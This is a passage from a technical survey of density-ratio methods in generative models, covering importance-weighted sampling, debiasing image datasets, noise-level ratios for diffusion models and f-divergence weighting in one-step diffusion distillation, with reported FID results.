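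A second use is to replace an expensive real-world test. Grover and colleagues trained a network to predict a simulated robot's next state and used it to estimate the total reward a new control policy would earn over 100 steps. A classifier gives a ratio for each predicted step, and each run is weighted by the product of its 100 ratios. For a swimming robot, the true reward was 36.7, and weighting changed the estimate from 100.4 to 25.7. For a humanoid, the true reward was 14,170, and weighting raised the estimate only from 8,417 to 9,372, while its standard error rose from 28 to 375. Products of ratios vary much more than single ratios, so a few runs get most of the weight.

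If a trainer needs samples rather than averages, Grover and colleagues suggest drawing T candidates from the model and keeping one, chosen with probability proportional to r̂. As T grows, the distribution of the kept samples approaches q(x)r̂(x), rescaled to add up to one. Unlike rejection sampling, this method doesn't require knowing the largest ratio, but it still can't produce kinds of examples that the model never generates.

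### A biased dataset in the model's place

The formula for r applies wherever the samples from q come from. Choi and colleagues use a large biased dataset as the samples from q and a small representative reference dataset as the samples from p. They weight each biased example by r and each reference example by 1, then train a generative model on both sets together. This requires knowing which set each image came from, but it doesn't require group labels.

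Conditions for reweighting are better here than with a model's samples, because both sets are photographs and no artifacts reveal which set an image came from. The method also assumes that the biased set contains every kind of example, only in the wrong proportions.

In the first test on CelebA, women made up 90% of the biased set and half of the reference set. The correct ratios are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for women and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for men, which give the biased set an effective sample size 36% of its real size. Because Choi and colleagues built the sets themselves, they could calculate the lowest loss any classifier could reach. This minimum depends only on the groups' proportions, as long as images within a group follow the same distribution in both sets and the groups don't overlap.

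| Biased set | Best possible loss | Classifier's loss | Share of the possible gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 0.591 | 0.605 | 86% |
| 80% women | 0.642 | 0.650 | 84% |
| Four groups, by gender and black hair | 0.619 | 0.654 | 53% |

Choi and colleagues call the two losses very close and conclude that the ratios are of high quality. But a classifier that always gives the two sets equal probability has a loss of 0.693, and the last column measures the losses relative to that baseline. By that measure, the classifier learned most of the difference between the sets when they differed in gender, but only about half of it with four groups.

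They then trained BigGAN with the weighted loss and compared each group's share of its output with the reference proportions. When the biased set was 90% women, weighting reduced the discrepancy by an average of 49% relative to equal weights, across reference sets ranging from a tenth of the biased set's size to its full size. The reduction was 24% with 80% women and 33% with four groups. In one batch of 100 faces generated by the weighted model, a gender classifier counted 52 women and 48 men.

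Another baseline was a GAN with an extra input indicating which dataset each image came from. Weighting beat it by 25% in the first setting but by only 4% with four groups, where the ratios were also the least accurate. A GAN trained on the reference set alone produced no recognisable images.

Image quality fell slightly. Choi and colleagues also point out that the additional images of men come from a small number of photographs, so the output becomes more balanced by gender but less varied in other respects.

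### A ratio for each noise level

*Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* addresses the same problem in diffusion models and first shows how using a single ratio per image fails. In a set of face photographs with 80% women, the discriminator gave more than 75% of the biased images weights below 0.01. If the reference set is half women, the correct weights are 0.625 for women and 2.5 for men, so nearly all of those estimates were far too low. Training with these weights amounts to training on the small reference set.

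A diffusion model trains on images with added noise, which makes the two sets more similar. The method therefore gives the discriminator the noise level t and trains it to estimate r_t = p_t/q_t, the ratio between the two noised distributions. In a two-dimensional test with 90:10 and 50:50 mixtures of two clusters, the discriminator was overconfident without noise, and its error fell quickly as noise increased. Averaged over all noise levels, the squared error of the noise-specific ratios was 39% of that of the ratio estimated without noise.

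How to use r_t takes some care. A diffusion model has to learn the score of the noised data, ∇log p_t, and the biased images only teach it ∇log q_t. Since p_t = q_t r_t, taking logarithms and gradients gives

∇log p_t = ∇log q_t + ∇log r_t.

The method adds the gradient of the discriminator's log-ratio to the usual training target and weights the loss by r_t. The addition matters much more than the weight. A weight on the clean image would change the average that the network learns for each noisy image, but r_t depends on the noisy image. It therefore gives the same weight to every clean image that could have produced that noisy image, and the average stays biased.

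An experiment with a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes are much rarer than others bears this out. With a reference set a quarter of the biased set's size, the FID was 8.45 without either change, 8.26 with the weight alone, 5.43 with the added gradient alone, and 5.59 with both. The full comparison on that dataset, by the reference set's size relative to the biased set, was:

| Training method | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
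|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set only | 16.47 | 11.56 | 10.77 | 5.19 |
| Both sets, equal weights | 12.99 | 10.75 | 8.45 | 7.35 |
| One ratio per clean image | 15.79 | 11.45 | 8.19 | 4.28 |
| A ratio at each noise level | 11.51 | 8.08 | 5.59 | 4.06 |

With a small reference set, weighting each image by a single ratio computed on the clean image did worse than equal weighting. The same happened on a face dataset that was 90% women, with a reference set of 1.25%. The FID was 11.68 with clean-image ratios, 8.59 with equal weights and 8.06 with ratios for each noise level.

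In the original CelebA, 46.5% of the images show women without black hair, and the aim was for each of four groups to make up a quarter. Women without black hair made up 42.8% of the ordinary model's output, 34.6% with clean ratios and 31.0% with noise-level ratios. The two weighted models had nearly equal FIDs, 2.43 and 2.40, so someone comparing them only by FID would have missed most of the difference.

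### Retraining a model on its own samples

A model that trains on its own output without weighting the samples tends to amplify its errors. NEON, a recent method, tries to exploit this by briefly fine-tuning a model on its own samples, then moving the parameters in the opposite direction. The argument for it is that samplers favour the most likely outputs, so self-training makes a model's outputs less varied and the reversal makes them more varied again.

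Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?*, show that this argument is incomplete. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the sampler always sharpens the model's distribution. The reversal then widens the model's distribution, which improves the fit if the model's standard deviation is 0.8 but worsens it if it is 1.25. The model's samples alone are therefore not enough to tell which direction to move the model.

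A comparison with real data does reveal it. If the samples have standard deviation s, then

log r(x) = log s − ½(1 − 1/s²)x²,

which rises towards the tails when the samples are too narrow and falls when they are too wide. Retraining on samples weighted by the exact ratio therefore moves the model the right way in both cases. There is a limit, however. The average of r² over the samples is s²/√(2s² − 1), which becomes infinite when s falls to 0.71. Below that, a few samples from the far tails dominate any weighted batch, and the model is too narrow to correct itself even with perfect ratios.

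Goyal and Yadav also suggest why reversal without ratios may often work. A Gaussian fitted to limited data in many dimensions comes out too narrow in some directions. When the number of dimensions is a fixed fraction of the number of examples and both are large, widening the fit improves it almost surely. They add that better samples don't prove the model has improved, because the change may only offset a distortion in the sampler.

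### The ratio inside the generator's update

Besides correcting finished samples and choosing training data, the density ratio can set how strongly each generated example affects the generator during training. The main application is distillation, in which a one-step generator learns to imitate a slow diffusion model, the teacher. A widely used method moves each generated sample in the direction of the teacher's score minus the generator's. This minimises reverse KL, which penalises missing modes only weakly. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (Xu, Nie and Vahdat, 2025) derives the corresponding update, called f-distill, for every f-divergence.

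The derivation takes four steps, with p as the teacher's density and q as the generator's:

1. The divergence is the integral of q f(p/q). If q rises slightly at one x, the divergence changes at the rate g(r) = f(r) − r f'(r), by the product rule.
2. Moving a generated sample a small distance shifts density from one place to another, so the divergence changes at the rate ∇g(r(x)).
3. The derivative of g is f'(r) − f'(r) − r f''(r) = −r f''(r), and ∇r = r∇log r. Together these give ∇g = −f''(r) r² ∇log r.
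4. Since r = p/q, ∇log r is the score difference ∇log p − ∇log q.

Averaging over the generator's random inputs z, with x = G(z), gives

∇_θ D_f(p‖q) = −E_z[ f''(r) r² (∇log p(x) − ∇log q(x)) ∂x/∂θ ].

Every f-divergence thus pushes a sample in the same direction, and f determines only the weight, h(r) = f''(r) r². For reverse KL, f''(r) = 1/r², so the weight is 1 everywhere, which recovers the older method. The table gives the weights that Xu and colleagues list, their values at three ratios, and the results on CIFAR-10.

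| Divergence | Weight h(r) | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = 10 | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softened reverse KL | 1/(r + 1) | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 2.21 | 0.60 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.13 | 0.60 |
| Jensen–Shannon | r/(r + 1) | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| Squared Hellinger | √r/4 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 1.99 | 0.63 |
| Jeffreys (KL in both directions) | r + 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 11 | 2.05 | 0.62 |
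| Forward KL, KL(p‖q) | r | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1.92 | 0.62 |

If the generator overproduces one sample tenfold and underproduces another tenfold, forward KL gives the underproduced sample 100 times the weight of the overproduced one. Reverse KL weights them equally, and softened reverse KL gives the overproduced one more weight. Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and Jeffreys all give the underproduced sample exactly ten times the weight of the other, because h(r) = r h(1/r) for any divergence that is symmetric in p and q.

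Like any weight on generated examples, h(r) has no effect where the generator produces no samples. But the score difference can move samples to new places, and f-distill applies the update at every noise level. At high noise, the distributions of zebra and dog images overlap, so the score difference can in principle move a generated dog towards the zebras. Any recovery of a missing mode would come from the score difference, which h(r) only scales.

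Large weights on rare samples increase variance. The forward-KL weight is r itself, whose variance grows quickly as the two distributions move apart, as in the earlier example of two bell curves. The Jensen–Shannon weight always lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed ¼. Errors in large ratios also have little effect on it, as with AdaGAN's formula. Raising r from 50 to 100 changes it from 0.98 to 0.99, while the forward-KL weight doubles.

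Xu and colleagues reduce the variance by dividing the ratios by their average within each band of noise levels, since the true average is 1, and then dividing the weights by their average in each batch. The first average is also the test described in the section on checking a discriminator, so a trainer who wants to run that test should record the average before dividing by it.

#### Results by divergence

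On CIFAR-10, the divergences that penalize missing modes most worked best, especially forward KL. Training with the discriminator alone, without the score difference, gave an FID of 2.60. The teacher, which uses 35 network evaluations per image, had an FID of 1.79.

The order changed on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, where Jensen–Shannon reached 1.16, forward KL 1.21 and reverse KL 1.27. Jensen–Shannon also trained more stably than forward KL. For text-to-image generation with Stable Diffusion as the teacher, Jensen–Shannon beat reverse KL by 7.42 to 8.17, and by 14.25 to 15.23 when training pushed the images to follow their prompts more closely. Xu and colleagues conclude that no divergence wins on every dataset. Coverage seems to matter more on small datasets, and low variance on large ones. The differences are modest, and reverse KL, whose weight needs no ratio, already gives most of the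 gain over training with a discriminator alone.

They also suggest that the weights help because the teacher's score is least reliable where real images are rare, and a weight that rises with r shrinks the update there. In a sample of 6,400 generated images, the ones with the largest score differences generally had the smallest weights.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-Instruct*, instead differentiate a formula that expresses the f-divergence between clean images as a sum over noise levels of h(r) times the *squared* score difference. On CIFAR-10 without class labels, they got FIDs of 1.46 for Jeffreys, 1.52 for both forward and reverse KL, 4.37 for Pearson chi-squared and 5.23 for Jensen–Shannon. Jensen–Shannon was the best choice on ImageNet in f-distill.

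Wang and colleagues blame numerically unstable weights for the Jensen–Shannon result. Their gradient has two parts, and the second contains the score difference cubed, multiplied by

2r² f''(r) + 4r³ f'''(r) + r⁴ f''''(r).

This factor is zero for forward KL, reverse KL and Jeffreys, the three that worked. For Pearson it is 4r², and for Jensen–Shannon it is −2r²/(r + 1)³, whose absolute value never exceeds 0.3. The ratio therefore probably doesn't destabilise Jensen–Shannon here, and the cubed score difference is a more likely cause. So a ranking of divergences from one method doesn't carry over to another.

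Their best result on ImageNet, an FID of 1.02, came from training with reverse KL until it converged and then continuing with forward KL. Training with forward KL from scratch scored 1.34, though longer training accounts for part of the difference. The order still makes sense when training relies on density ratios, because reverse KL can bring the distributions close together before the weights start to depend on how far apart they are.

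### Replacing the scores with the ratio

Step 4 of the derivation also allows an update without score networks. If the score difference is ∇log r, and the raw output V of a logistic discriminator estimates log r, then the gradient of V with respect to the image gives the whole update. *DiffRatio* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains one discriminator across all noise levels and uses its gradient in place of both the teacher's score and the network that tracks the generator's score.

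The update is ∇V for reverse KL and D∇V for Jensen–Shannon, since D = r/(r + 1). The usual GAN loss, which maximises log D on generated samples, gives (1 − D)∇V, the update for softened reverse KL. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues got FIDs of 3.81 with reverse KL, 2.39 with Jensen–Shannon and 4.87 with softened reverse KL. The order is the same as in f-distill, but the gaps are much larger. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, Jensen–Shannon reached an FID of 1.41 with one network evaluation, while a diffusion model of the same size reached 2.01 with 126 evaluations.

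After training, the same discriminator can select among finished samples using the resampling method described above. Choosing one image from 10 candidates lowered the FID from 1.41 to 1.35, and choosing from 100 lowered it to 1.32. The candidates can be generated in parallel, but a hundredfold increase in compute is a lot for a 0.09 reduction in FID.

The initial weights mattered far more than the density ratio for keeping the output varied. Generators that started from random weights collapsed on images. Chen and colleagues then started from diffusion models trained on 10, 50 or 90 of the CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10. The generator still collapsed with 10 classes, but not with 50 or 90, which gave FIDs of 6.20 and 6.01. Starting from a model trained on CIFAR-10 itself gave 2.39. As in the zebra example, the discriminator could improve the generator's images but could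 not add variety that was missing at the start.

At the largest scale, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) distilled text-to-image models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters without using density ratios. Their method, described in *Intrinsic Distribution Matching*, uses the plain reverse-KL update, in which every sample has a weight of 1. It gets both scores from the generator itself and has no discriminator. To catch errors left by the learned scores, it also matches the means and standard deviations of the generator's internal features between generated and reference images. With two network evaluations per image, the smaller model scored 94.25% on rendering long Chinese texts and 90.20% on English ones, 2.63 and 0.32 points above the next-best method. These results show that a method can do well at that size without ratio weights, but not that ratio weights would fail.

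### Where the ratios come from and how accurate they are

Nearly all this work trains a discriminator D with the logistic loss and estimates r as D/(1 − D). For diffusion models the discriminator usually also receives the noise level, so one network can estimate the ratio at every level. Xu and colleagues train only a small classification head on the frozen teacher's features, which simplifies training and gave better results on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues use the encoder of a diffusion network, which is about half the size of a full score network. In f-distill the discriminator is trained on real images rather than the teacher's, so it estimates the ratio of data to generator instead of the ratio of teacher to generator that the formula requires.

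Direct tests of accuracy are mostly confined to toy problems. One test compared the noise-level ratios for biased data with the true ratios on two clusters in the plane. Chen and colleagues used 40 Gaussians in the plane, where they could calculate the data's score and closely approximate the generator's. At every noise level, the discriminator's gradient was closer to the true score difference than the difference of two learned scores was. On images, the closest thing to a direct test is Choi and colleagues' comparison of the classifier's loss with the best possible loss, which used two sets of photographs and no generated images.

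Xu and colleagues found that the discriminator's ratios were inaccurate early in text-to-image training, so they started from a model already trained with reverse KL, whose constant weight is unaffected by inaccurate ratios.

Some uses of the discriminator need less accuracy than others. Suppose its output V is too high by the same constant everywhere, for instance because nobody corrected for unequal numbers of real and generated examples. The gradient ∇V doesn't change, so the reverse-KL update is unaffected. Forward-KL weights all grow by the same factor, and rescaling them within the batch removes it. Self-normalising does the same for weights on finished samples. The Jensen–Shannon weights also change, but rescaling can't correct them, because r/(r + 1) flattens out at a different value of r.
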